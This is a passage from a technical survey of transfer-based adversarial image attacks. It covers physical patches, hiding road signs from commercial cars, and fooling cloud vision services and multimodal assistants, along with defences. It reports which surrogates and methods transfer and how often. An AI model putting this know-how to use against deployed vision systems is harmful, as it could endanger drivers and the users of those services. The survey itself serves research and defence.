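Physical attacks can also use larger changes than most digital tests allow. In the digital comparisons, strongly robust surrogates did badly against standard targets when each colour value could change by at most 4/255, but often did well at 16/255. Patches and stickers have no such limit, but they cover only part of the image, so the digital results may not carry over to them.

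*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* provides some evidence for the first step in this argument, finding that smooth, continuous textures better resist interference from the environment. But attackers can get smooth patterns without a robust surrogate, and many physical attacks do so by penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. To show that robust surrogates have a separate advantage, an experiment would have to compare them with standard surrogates while keeping this penalty and the simulated conditions the same. None of the physical studies discussed here makes this comparison.

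Several of them use robust models or features in other ways. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) comes closest to using a robust surrogate. It attacks vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. The researchers wanted a robust surrogate because of the digital results on transfer, but they considered adversarial training of such a large model impractical, so they imitate it during the attack. For each training image, they first find a small invisible perturbation that makes the attack less effective, then improve the patch so that it works despite the perturbation. The surrogate's weights do not change, so the experiment does not test a surrogate that is itself robust.

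*REAP* (2022), a benchmark for adversarial patches on traffic signs, varies the robustness of the target model. All the attacks had limited success against adversarially trained models. Patches transferred from another model or from synthetic data were the least successful in most cases. These results suggest that adversarial training protects sign detectors against patches, but they don't show which surrogate an attacker should choose.

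### Feature-level patches

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, made patches containing recognisable objects or patterns, partly to learn what a classifier associates with each class. In one digital example, the patches that made a classifier label a bee as a fly contained coloured circles, and pasting a picture of a traffic light next to a bee had the same effect.

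The attack uses an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures from a list of numbers. It alters the generator's internal values instead of individual pixels, so the result tends to contain whole shapes and textures. It also penalises sharp pixel differences and patches that look like the target class. "Robust" in the title describes the patches, which work on many images and under many conditions, rather than the classifier, which was a standard ResNet50.

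Adversarially trained networks had two supporting roles. Casper and colleagues found that using them to help assess whether a patch looked like a class other than the target made the patches easier for people to interpret. Two robust ResNet50 networks were also among the seven surrogates in a digital transfer test.

For the physical test, they generated 100 patches, printed the ten that worked best digitally and photographed each beside nine household objects. In the resulting 90 photographs, the ResNet50 gave the target class an average probability of 0.312, down by less than half from the digital result. The probabilities varied widely (standard deviation 0.318). The attack had full access to this ResNet50, so the test shows how well the patches work when printed and photographed, but not whether they transfer to an unseen model.

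To test transfer, Casper and colleagues made new patches on the seven surrogates and tried them digitally on a standard ResNet50. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction produced an average target-class probability above 0.1. The test was not repeated without the two robust surrogates, so the results don't show whether those two helped.

### Physical examples built from robust features

The most direct test of robust features in printed images comes from Wang, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*. They argue that earlier perturbations fail in front of cameras and on unseen models for the same reason, namely that they alter non-robust features. Their attack covers the features of the original object with robust features of the target class. It has two stages:

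1. Encode images of the target class as lists of numbers, and adjust these until the decoded pictures are recognisable to several surrogates even with added noise.
2. Blend the result into the original image, concentrating on the areas that matter most to the surrogates' predictions. The same optimisation removes changes that the attack does not need, so that the final image stays close to the original.

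All three surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121) are ordinary models. The features are robust in a weaker sense than Ilyas and colleagues define, because the optimisation adds only noise rather than the most damaging perturbation. A pattern that survives noise may still be easy to reverse deliberately, but resistance to noise and blur is probably more useful for a camera test.

Wang and colleagues compared their attack with four others on the three surrogates and nine unseen ImageNet classifiers. The digital test used 1,000 images, each with a random target class. For the physical test, they printed 100 of the adversarial images and photographed them with a phone from 10 cm away. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier predicted the target class. The table shows the average success rate on the nine unseen models. The last column comes from a separate test at a steep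 angle.

| Attack | Digital | Printed | Printed, at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 56% | 44% | 22% |
| CleanSheet (perturbation) | 40% | 19% | 9% |
| RFLA (simulated reflected light) | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| Copy/Paste (patch, from Casper and colleagues) | 21% | 14% | 8% |
| TPA (textured patch) | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The attack based on robust features was the most successful in every column. After printing, it kept almost four fifths of its digital success, compared with about half for CleanSheet and about two thirds for the others. Its changes were also the least visible of the five attacks by two standard measures of similarity to the original image, so larger changes do not explain its advantage.

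Success still depended on how closely the target resembled a surrogate. The printed images fooled VGG-19 and DenseNet-169, which belong to the same families as surrogates, 67% and 69% of the time. They fooled GoogLeNet only 23% of the time and ViT, the only transformer, 14% of the time. Evidently, some features that survive being photographed are not used by every kind of model.

Moving to unseen models reduced the attack's success far more than printing did. On the surrogates, the attack succeeded on about 99% of digital images and 83% of printed ones. On unseen models, it succeeded on 56% of digital images. If the two losses were independent, success on printed images against unseen models would be about 47%, close to the 44% that Wang and colleagues measured. Printing cut CleanSheet's success by about half on both surrogates and unseen models, so its losses also roughly multiplied.

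The conditions were mild, since the objects were flat prints photographed from 10 to 20 cm away rather than things in a natural scene. Even so, increasing the camera's tilt from 15° to 45° cut the attack's success on unseen models from 39% to 22%. The study supports the idea that patterns shared between models also remain more effective when photographed. It does not test whether an adversarially trained surrogate would find such patterns more easily, because all the surrogates were standard.

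### Recent tests on detectors and face recognition

Attacks on object detectors have given mixed results after printing. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* tested patches from two existing attacks on five objects. The printed patches lowered the detectors' average confidence only from 0.96 to 0.88 for YOLOv3 and from 0.98 to 0.93 for Faster R-CNN, so they had mostly stopped working.

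*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the opposite for a newer attack. Its patches, made jointly on two detectors, substantially weakened other detectors and still had high success rates after being printed and photographed. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the attacks differ. Together they show that digital success is a poor predictor of physical success unless the attack was designed for printing.

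Face recognition is somewhat easier to attack, since the person usually stands near the camera and faces it. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a greyscale pattern to be worn on the face. They built it from soft-edged spots, using only the similarity scores that the face recognition model ArcFace gives to pairs of pictures. This took about 10,000 queries, all of which they could run on a computer. The pattern worked in physical tests and also fooled FaceNet, a model they had not queried.

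This design sends its queries to a surrogate, which avoids the effort of making them physically. It also needs no gradients. Its soft spots are coarse by design, which is another way to make a pattern that survives the camera without a robust surrogate. But ArcFace and FaceNet are research models, and a commercial system may add checks that they lack, such as a test for whether a live person is present.

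### Traffic sign recognition in commercial vehicles

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test on real products discussed here, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Many new cars use a camera to recognise road signs and display them to the driver. Earlier academic attacks on this function had each been tried on at most one vehicle model, and only once.

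Wang and colleagues tested four vehicle models from 2023 and 2024, made by four of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They did not reveal which result belongs to which vehicle, and they informed the manufacturers. They chose three attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests, including a later version of the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. All three were hiding attacks, which are meant to stop the car from recognising a sign.

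The researchers generated each attack using two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and applied it to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which gave five functions to attack and 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and function. They ran each combination three times, on the roof of a car park in sunny weather. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

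| Vehicle and sign | Remembers the sign | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. Every car recognised every unaltered sign, so the two successes were not ordinary recognition errors.

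Both successes were against the stop sign function of the same car, but they came from different attacks. Each attack worked with only one of the two surrogates, a different one in each case. One of these attacks had the lowest originally reported transfer rate of the three, at 18.9%. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle. Transfer rates between academic models therefore poorly predicted which attacks would work on products.

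Three runs are enough to show that two of the attacks can work reliably, but not to rule out occasional success by the others. An attack that works 40% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in five. Wang and colleagues also had to recreate the attacks because none of the original code was public. With full access to the detectors, two of their versions did about as well as the originals and one did better, so poor copies are unlikely to be the main reason for the failures.

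They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts all sales of the brands they may have tested, although a brand may use different systems in different car models.

### Sign memory

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is out of view, which may explain part of the gap between academic and commercial results. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Object tracking usually keeps a detection for no more than about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's location.

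Memory makes hiding a sign harder. If the car recognises the sign even briefly during its approach, it will remember it, so a hiding attack has to succeed throughout. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that does not exist, has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach contains m periods long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in period i with probability fᵢ. Wang and colleagues calculate the chance of overall success as

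hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

With a 50% chance of success in each of five periods, a hiding attack succeeds overall 3.1% of the time and an appearing attack 96.9%. Studies that average success over all video frames would report 50% for both.

They then printed the attacks on stop signs and tested them outdoors on academic detectors. On six detectors that had not been used to create the attacks, hiding succeeded in an average of 39.1% of frames, but the formula gave an estimated success rate of only 12.6% over a car's whole approach to the sign. For one earlier method that included both kinds of attack, the estimated success rate on unseen detectors was 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing. Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on the cars, so no commercial result supports the 64.2% estimate.

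The formulas assume that success in one period is independent of success in the next. In practice, the same sticker in the same light is likely to keep working or keep failing. This would make hiding easier than the formulas imply and make appearing more difficult.

Memory also cannot explain the differences between the cars. C1 did not remember stop signs, yet it resisted all six attacks, while C2 did remember them and was the only car they fooled. The cars' detectors must differ in other ways, but their designs are secret. The test speed may also have affected the results, because the cars drove at only 5 mph for safety and so had more time to recognise each sign than they would at normal speeds. The same hiding attacks could work better at those speeds, according to the researchers' formula.

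Both surrogates in the vehicle tests were ordinary detectors, so it is unknown whether a robust surrogate would have fooled more of the cars. Since 28 of the 30 combinations failed, there was plenty of room for improvement.

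## Tests on commercial image services and vision-language models

Cloud image services and AI assistants receive the attacker's image as a file, so the perturbation does not have to survive being printed and photographed, as it does on a road sign. But the attacker does not know what data the company used for training, how the service resizes or compresses images, or what kind of model it runs. Success rates on laboratory models have poorly predicted success rates on these services, and researchers disagree about whether laboratory findings on robust surrogates apply to them.

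### Counting success when labels differ

An ImageNet classifier chooses one class from a fixed list, whereas a cloud service usually returns several labels from a much larger list, each with a confidence score. AWS Rekognition, for example, labelled one picture of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). These labels are reasonable, but a test that checks only the top one would count the answer as an error even before any attack.

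Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) worked out a way to count errors on such services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. For each image class, they looked at a service's responses to unaltered photographs and listed by hand the labels they would accept. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Amazon and Google, and below 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, whose services give many labels low scores.

An adversarial image counts as "misclassified" if the response contains no accepted label for the true class, and as "matched" if the response contains an accepted label for the wrong class that the surrogate chose. If a response names both classes, the image is matched but not misclassified, so a targeted attack can count as successful even when the service names the true class.

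The hand-made lists can bias both rates. If a list omits correct labels, some right answers count as errors and the misclassification rate is too high. If it includes overly broad labels, such as "sports" for a baseball, it hides errors and makes matches too easy. Mao and colleagues found some broad labels in their own lists but consider the effect on their conclusions small.

### A study of four cloud services

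Mao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. They took 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and altered each with 180 combinations of surrogate model and attack, which gave 36,000 adversarial images. They did the same with 200 photographs of people to test gender classification, which Google did not offer.

Mao and colleagues mostly used ResNets of three depths as surrogates, with or without pretraining on ImageNet. They trained the surrogates on ordinary photographs, on randomly transformed ones, or with adversarial training. The nine attacks ranged from the single-step method to those that search for the smallest successful perturbation. Attacks with a fixed l∞ budget used 0.1 of the pixel range (about 25/255), which left faint but visible noise.

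The misclassification rate, averaged over all attacks on ResNet surrogates, was 23.2% on Google, 19.3% on Baidu, 7.1% on Amazon and 6.4% on Alibaba. The matching rate was between 2.9% and 10.0%. Mao and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the services, since other classes or label lists could change the order.

Mao and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each choice mattered when the others varied. For object recognition, adversarial training of the surrogate changed both rates by about one percentage point or less. Pretraining and the type of training data together explained about an additional 1% of the variation in misclassification, while the choice of attack explained another 24%. They concluded that adversarial training is not strongly correlated with transfer to real services.

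For gender, adversarially training the surrogate made the attacks less successful, and the effect was statistically significant. It lowered the share of women the services labelled as men by an estimated 2.1 points, and the share of men they labelled as women by 1.6 points. The first rate averaged only about 6% across the three services, so adversarial training cut it by roughly a third.

The study compares surrogates with and without adversarial training but does not vary the strength of that training. If transfer rises at low robustness and falls at high robustness, testing a single level could show a gain, a loss or no change. Mao and colleagues also used a training method from 2016 that is usually run with single-step attacks, so their surrogates may have been less robust than those trained with later methods.

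Much of the misclassification may not have come from transfer. In a further test, Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every colour value by 0.1, without using gradients, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. These images caused misclassification rates of 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon, all well above the averages for the real attacks. Those averages include attacks that make very small perturbations, but the noise also did better than many attacks with the same l∞ budget.

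Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that a large l2 norm makes adversarial examples more transferable. A simpler explanation is that heavy noise makes the photograph harder for any model to classify, in which case the surrogate's training would have little effect on the misclassification rate.

Single-step attacks caused more errors on the services than their iterative versions did, as sometimes happens between research models. Other laboratory findings did not carry over. Earlier work had found VGG networks to be unusually good surrogates, but no family of networks was consistently best against the services. Pretraining the surrogate lowered misclassification of objects by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by 2.0. Mao and colleagues conclude that "similarity" between a surrogate and a service is hard to define, since greater similarity should have raised both measures.

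### The disputed finding on robust surrogates

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) disputes the finding on adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues sent adversarial images to Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba using the code that Mao and colleagues had released, so both studies counted success the same way. But Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of adversarial training, using l2 robustness parameters of 1 and 5. Their surrogates were ResNet50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on ImageNette, its ten-class subset.

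The table shows the percentage of images that each service misclassified. The last row is for a surrogate trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and a penalty on input gradients, one of the alternatives to adversarial training described earlier.

| Surrogate training | Amazon, 8/255 | Amazon, 16/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Baidu, 16/255 | Alibaba, 8/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
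| Standard | 9.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 53.8 | 18.6 | 52.2 |
| Robustness parameter 1 | 9.6 | 24.0 | 38.2 | 60.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 |
| Robustness parameter 5 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 53.4 | 15.6 | 60.0 |
| SAM with input gradient penalty | 11.0 | 28.4 | 54.2 | 63.8 | 55.8 | 93.4 |

The surrogate with a robustness parameter of 1 did better than the standard one in every column, though by only 0.2 points in the first. The more robust surrogate did worse than the standard one on all three services at 8/255, but at 16/255 it did better on Amazon and Alibaba and about equally well on Baidu. Comparisons of research models show the same dependence on the perturbation budget.

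Targeted attacks at 16/255 followed a similar pattern. Replacing the standard surrogate with the moderately robust one raised the matching rate from 23.8% to 33.2% on Amazon, from 16.6% to 27.6% on Baidu and from 6.4% to 13.8% on Alibaba. With the more robust surrogate, the rates fell to 27.6%, 17.0% and 5.0%.

The Amazon figures also show a problem with the matching rate. At 8/255, the standard surrogate's images had a matching rate of 23.0% and a misclassification rate of 9.4%. On an ordinary classifier, the matching rate cannot exceed the misclassification rate, because every image given the target class is also misclassified. Doubling the budget raised the matching rate by less than a point. Amazon probably returns some labels that count as target matches even without an attack. The differences between surrogates are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

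Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence on whether a surrogate's robustness matters, because they varied it and Mao and colleagues did not. The two studies may not conflict. Mao and colleagues averaged over nine attacks, some of which hardly transferred from any surrogate. They also trained their surrogates on only about 4,000 photographs, and half of the surrogates had no pretraining. A benefit that depends on the right level of robustness, a strong attack and a well-trained surrogate could easily disappear in such an average. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only one set of ten classes and reported no measure of random variation for the services.

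The surrogates ranked in broadly the same order on the services as in the laboratory, but their success rates differed. At 16/255, untargeted examples from the surrogate trained with SAM alone had fooled every local ImageNette model at least 75% of the time. They fooled Alibaba 68.2% of the time, Baidu 59.2% and Amazon 16.4%. Alibaba had the lowest misclassification rate in Mao and colleagues' study but the highest in this one for several surrogates, which supports their warning against ranking the services.

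### Why a shared image encoder could favour transfer

Vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary sentences. A typical one has three parts. An image encoder e turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projector p converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model h writes the answer. For an image x and a question q, the answer is

h( p( e(x) ), q ).

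Training a good image encoder takes a very large number of images, so developers often reuse a public one, most commonly a version of CLIP. An attacker who knows only the encoder can therefore attack the models built on it. For example, the attacker can perturb a photograph of a dog until the encoder represents it almost exactly like a photograph of a truck. Each of these models then receives nearly the same numbers for both pictures, so its projector and language model have little information to tell them apart.

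*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested several attacks on LLaVA, an open vision-language model that uses the CLIP-L/14 encoder. All of them transferred best when the surrogate was also CLIP-L/14, and substantially worse when it was a different encoder. With the matching encoder, the best earlier attack succeeded 46.0% of the time and the paper's own attack 55.4%.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of AI agents that act on visual input, measured how well one attack transferred from CLIP-L/14 to other encoders. Success fell from 82% on CLIP-L/14 to 52% on EVA-CLIP, a related model, and to 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, which are not CLIP models. The study calls these rounded figures preliminary, but they suggest that a substantial part of an attack's success carries over to models other than CLIP, though some of it is specific to CLIP.

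The same study tested different surrogates against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A single open vision-language model as surrogate gave a success rate of 13% or 16%, two together gave 41%, and four gave only 45%. The study suggests that most of the transfer occurs because the surrogates all derive from CLIP. If so, a second surrogate would help mainly by removing what is specific to the first. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) similarly describes the obstacle to transfer as parts of the surrogate's gradient that do not align with the target's.

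Transfer can depend on shared training data as well as a shared encoder. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) found that several well-known attacks transferred only between models trained on the same dataset, even with CLIP as the surrogate. This seriously limits their use against commercial services, whose training data attackers usually cannot identify. The study reports better transfer across datasets with its own CLIP-based attack.

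### Robust encoders inside LLaVA

Researchers have adversarially trained CLIP encoders to make vision-language models harder to fool. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, which trains the encoder to represent a perturbed image much as the original CLIP represents the clean one. This lets a developer swap the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest. In direct attacks, LLaVA with the standard encoder wrote the attacker's chosen sentence whatever the picture showed. With FARE, its captions stayed close to those for the clean images. SimCLIP also keeps its representations close to CLIP's. An earlier encoder, TeCoA, came from image classification research and was trained on image labels.

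If many developers adopt such encoders, an attacker could use a public one as the surrogate. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, whose results on classifiers and purifiers appeared earlier. They built four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same projector and language model, each with a different ViT-L/14 encoder (standard CLIP, FARE, TeCoA or SimCLIP).

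They chose 500 photograph-question pairs that all four systems answered correctly. They ran 100 steps of untargeted PGD on each photograph, using the gradient through the whole surrogate system to make the correct answer less likely. They then gave the altered photograph and the unchanged question to the other three systems. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers at a budget of 4/255. Where the surrogate and target are the same, the figure is for a white-box attack.

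| Target encoder | Standard CLIP surrogate | FARE surrogate | TeCoA surrogate | SimCLIP surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 35.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| FARE | 0.0 | 13.8 | 6.4 | 11.8 |
| TeCoA | 0.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 6.0 |
| SimCLIP | 0.0 | 11.6 | 6.2 | 12.8 |

Images made on standard CLIP almost never fooled the robust systems, although the robust encoders share its architecture. Images made on one robust encoder fooled the other robust systems only 8.2% of the time on average, but white-box attacks on those systems did not succeed much more often. Images made on the public FARE encoder fooled the SimCLIP system 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for an attack with full access to that system.

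Transfer was strongest between FARE and SimCLIP, the two encoders trained to stay close to CLIP's representations, and about half as strong between TeCoA and either of them. The similarity between robust encoders therefore seems to depend on how they were trained as well as on their robustness.

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, adversarial examples from robust surrogates fooled the other robust systems 23.8% to 34.8% of the time and the standard CLIP system 28.2% to 31.0% of the time. Examples from standard CLIP still fooled the robust systems less than 1% of the time. Results for robust classifiers depended on the budget in a similar way.

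Damage to the image may partly explain the higher rates at 16/255, but it cannot fully explain them. Against the FARE and SimCLIP systems, transferred examples did about as well as white-box ones, and images made on TeCoA fooled the SimCLIP system slightly more often than images made on SimCLIP itself (34.8% against 33.2%). This would be expected if the perturbations hid the contents of the photograph and left the system to guess. However, images made on FARE and SimCLIP fooled the TeCoA system only 25.0% and 23.8% of the time, compared with 35.8% for a white-box attack, a gap that damage alone would not produce.

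Guessing may also explain why the white-box attack on the standard system caused so few errors (35.0% at 4/255 and 39.6% at 16/255). A language model can often guess the answer to a question such as "Is it daytime?" with little help from the picture. Causing a wrong answer is therefore a stricter test of an attack than changing an image description, so the rates are hard to compare with those from studies that use descriptions.

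The main limitation of the experiment is that all four systems shared one language model and one projector. The attack used gradients through both, so some perturbations may exploit weaknesses in those parts as well as in the encoder. Wang and colleagues reply that the shared parts do not guarantee transfer, since images made on standard CLIP failed against the robust systems. However, the shared parts could still increase transfer between similar encoders. Transfer might be weaker between systems that pair FARE and SimCLIP with different language models.

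The three robust encoders also all derive from CLIP, and newer ones may depart further from it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that staying close to CLIP limits how robust an encoder can become. They trained LLaVA to work with encoders adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and captions. Under strong attacks, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about images was 11.7% higher on average with these encoders than with encoders tied to CLIP. Wang and colleagues did not test encoders of this kind, so it is unclear whether FARE would be a good surrogate for them.

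### Attacks on commercial assistants

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) set the pattern for transfer attacks on assistants. It used a public CLIP model to make adversarial images, then tested them on larger vision-language models such as MiniGPT-4. Most later tests are loosely targeted. Researchers perturb a source image so that the surrogates' representation of it resembles their representation of a different target image, then ask the assistant to describe the perturbed image. They score how closely the description matches the target image, usually from 0 to 1, and count the attack as successful if the score passes a threshold.

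Older attacks now fail by this measure. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested four, including the 2023 attack, against GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, two Claude 4.6 models and two Gemini models. At a threshold of 0.9, all 24 success rates were 0.0%.

A threshold of 0.9 is strict, since a description can be badly wrong without closely matching the target image. Even at a threshold of 0.5, however, none of these attacks could have succeeded more than 12% of the time, because their average similarity scores were between 0.022 and 0.060. They might still have made the assistants misdescribe the source image in other ways, which this measure does not capture.

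Newer attacks do much better. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7, so the newer model was no harder to fool. The attack also transferred to two large open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B, where it beat the next-best method by 11.9 and 8.1 points.

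The most recent commercial models tested are those in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026). The paper used 1,000 pairs of source and target images against each of five models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier method. The largest improvement was 30.7 percentage points, from 25.0% to 55.7%, on one version of GPT-5.6. The improvement was only 7.3 points on Claude Opus 5 and 9.9 on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

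These differences come from changes to the attack. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier methods transferred weakly because they matched only the surrogate's final-layer output, which overfits the perturbation to that surrogate.

None of these results on commercial assistants compares a robust surrogate with a standard one. The 2023 study, *Grounding-Driven Attack* and *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* used ordinary public models, and the published comparisons on GPT-5.6 and Claude vary the attack method. The experiment by Wang and colleagues used robust surrogates, but only against versions of LLaVA. Slightly or moderately robust surrogates have yet to be tested against commercial assistants, but they might well help, since Springer and colleagues found that such a surrogate greatly improved targeted transfer to CLIP.

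In the LLaVA experiment, adversarial images made on standard CLIP had almost no effect on robust encoders, even with perturbations of up to 16/255. If the recent attacks also used standard surrogates, their success rates near 70% would suggest that the commercial assistants do not use strongly robust encoders. This is uncertain, because the companies do not publish details of their encoders and attacks designed for transfer might get past a robust encoder that resists PGD.

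Researchers usually send test images through a programming interface, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) also used the ordinary browser pages of three assistants. In one example, a GPT-5 model, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. In another, a picture of a bird was altered to be seen as a pair of scissors, but the assistants' descriptions only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds. Model responses also guide the attack, so it may not strictly be a transfer attack.

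## Defending against attacks built on public robust models

A public robust model protects the developers who adopt it, but it also gives attackers a surrogate that resembles the defended systems. Training the target on adversarial examples made on public models, including robust ones, has given the best published results against attacks from such surrogates. This defence relies on keeping the target's weights secret.

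### The disclosure game

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum use game theory to estimate what a defender loses by revealing whether a model is defended. The game works as follows:

1. The defender deploys either a standard model or a defended one.
2. The attacker, who uses one fixed attack, makes adversarial examples on either a standard surrogate or a defended one.
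3. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate on those examples, averaged over all the targets of the chosen kind in their experiments. The defender wants this rate to be as low as possible.

The table gives the payoffs, in per cent, for the VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet.

| Surrogate | Standard target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

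Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. A defender who expects a standard surrogate should deploy a defended model. The attacker should then switch to a defended surrogate, against which a standard model makes slightly fewer errors. But if the defender deploys a standard model, the attacker should return to the standard surrogate. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both players do best by choosing at random. The defender uses a standard model with the probability q that makes the two surrogates equally good for the attacker:

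58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. By the same reasoning, the attacker uses a standard surrogate 5.3% of the time.

In the second version, the defender commits to one kind of model and discloses the choice before the attacker moves. The attacker then picks a surrogate to match, so the error rate would be 58.16% for a standard model and 36.41% for a defended one. The defender therefore chooses the defended model, and the error rate is 0.34 percentage points higher than it would be without disclosure.

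On CIFAR-10, a defended model does better against VNI-FGSM whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so disclosing the defense does not raise the error rate. Across nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure raised the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could choose the attack as well as the surrogate, disclosure did not raise the error rate on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

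Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security even when the attacker learns only whether the target is defended. But the effect is small, and most of it comes from errors the models make without any attack. On clean images, the standard ImageNet models have an error rate of 24.22% and the defended ones 28.34%. VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate adds 10.62 points for the standard models and 8.07 for the defended ones. If the payoffs counted only these added errors, a defended model would be the better choice against either surrogate, and disclosure would not harm the defender. By the same calculation, the harm from disclosure disappears in seven of the 11 cases, where secrecy helps only because it lets the defender sometimes use a model that is more accurate on clean images.

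In this game, a defender can disclose how often it uses each model but has to hide which one handles each input. Suppose a company announced that it used a standard model for a random 21.5% of inputs. The attacker's success rate would still be 36.07% with either surrogate, so the announcement would not help the attacker.

Randomising offers less protection if the attacker can try more than once. If the company made a new random choice for each submission, an attacker who sent the same image five times would have a 70% chance of reaching the standard model at least once.

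### The case against secrecy

A defender can rarely count on keeping a defence secret. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, assume that the attacker will find the best public surrogate, because a few queries can be enough to identify a good one. They add that attackers can extract the weights of a model that runs on users' devices. Wang and colleagues point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that even a private system often follows a published method. A public model trained the same way may therefore be a good surrogate.

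Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from finding flaws. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine published defences on two datasets, and on each dataset seven of them improved accuracy by less than 25% against a black-box attacker who adapted to the defence. If these defences had been kept secret, their users would not have had this warning.

Early defences tried to hide the model's gradients instead of its design, but Awad and colleagues note that adaptive attacks later got around them. A recent experiment shows why unusable gradients do not stop transfer. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses, which left them with small gradients that changed direction erratically. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% after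 ordinary training. Yet adversarial examples made on ordinary networks still transferred to it effectively, because the training had made such examples harder to find but had not removed them, and an attacker could find them on another model.

Fenaux and colleagues accept that secrecy is not enough on its own. Their results support keeping a working defence secret, but give no reason to rely on secrecy instead of a defence.

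### Training models to differ

Another approach is to make the target respond differently from the surrogate. Two methods do this within an ensemble, a group of models that classify each image together. Both aim to prevent an adversarial example that fools one member from fooling the others.

*TRS* trains the members to have dissimilar gradients and smooth losses, the two conditions that limit transfer in its upper bound. For N models, the training loss is

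average over models of L(Fᵢ) + average over pairs of R(Fᵢ, Fⱼ),

where L is the ordinary classification loss and R is the penalty on each pair.

*DVERGE* (2020) works on the patterns that the models use. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives its training objective, which amounts to three steps:

1. Take two training images, such as a dog and a truck.
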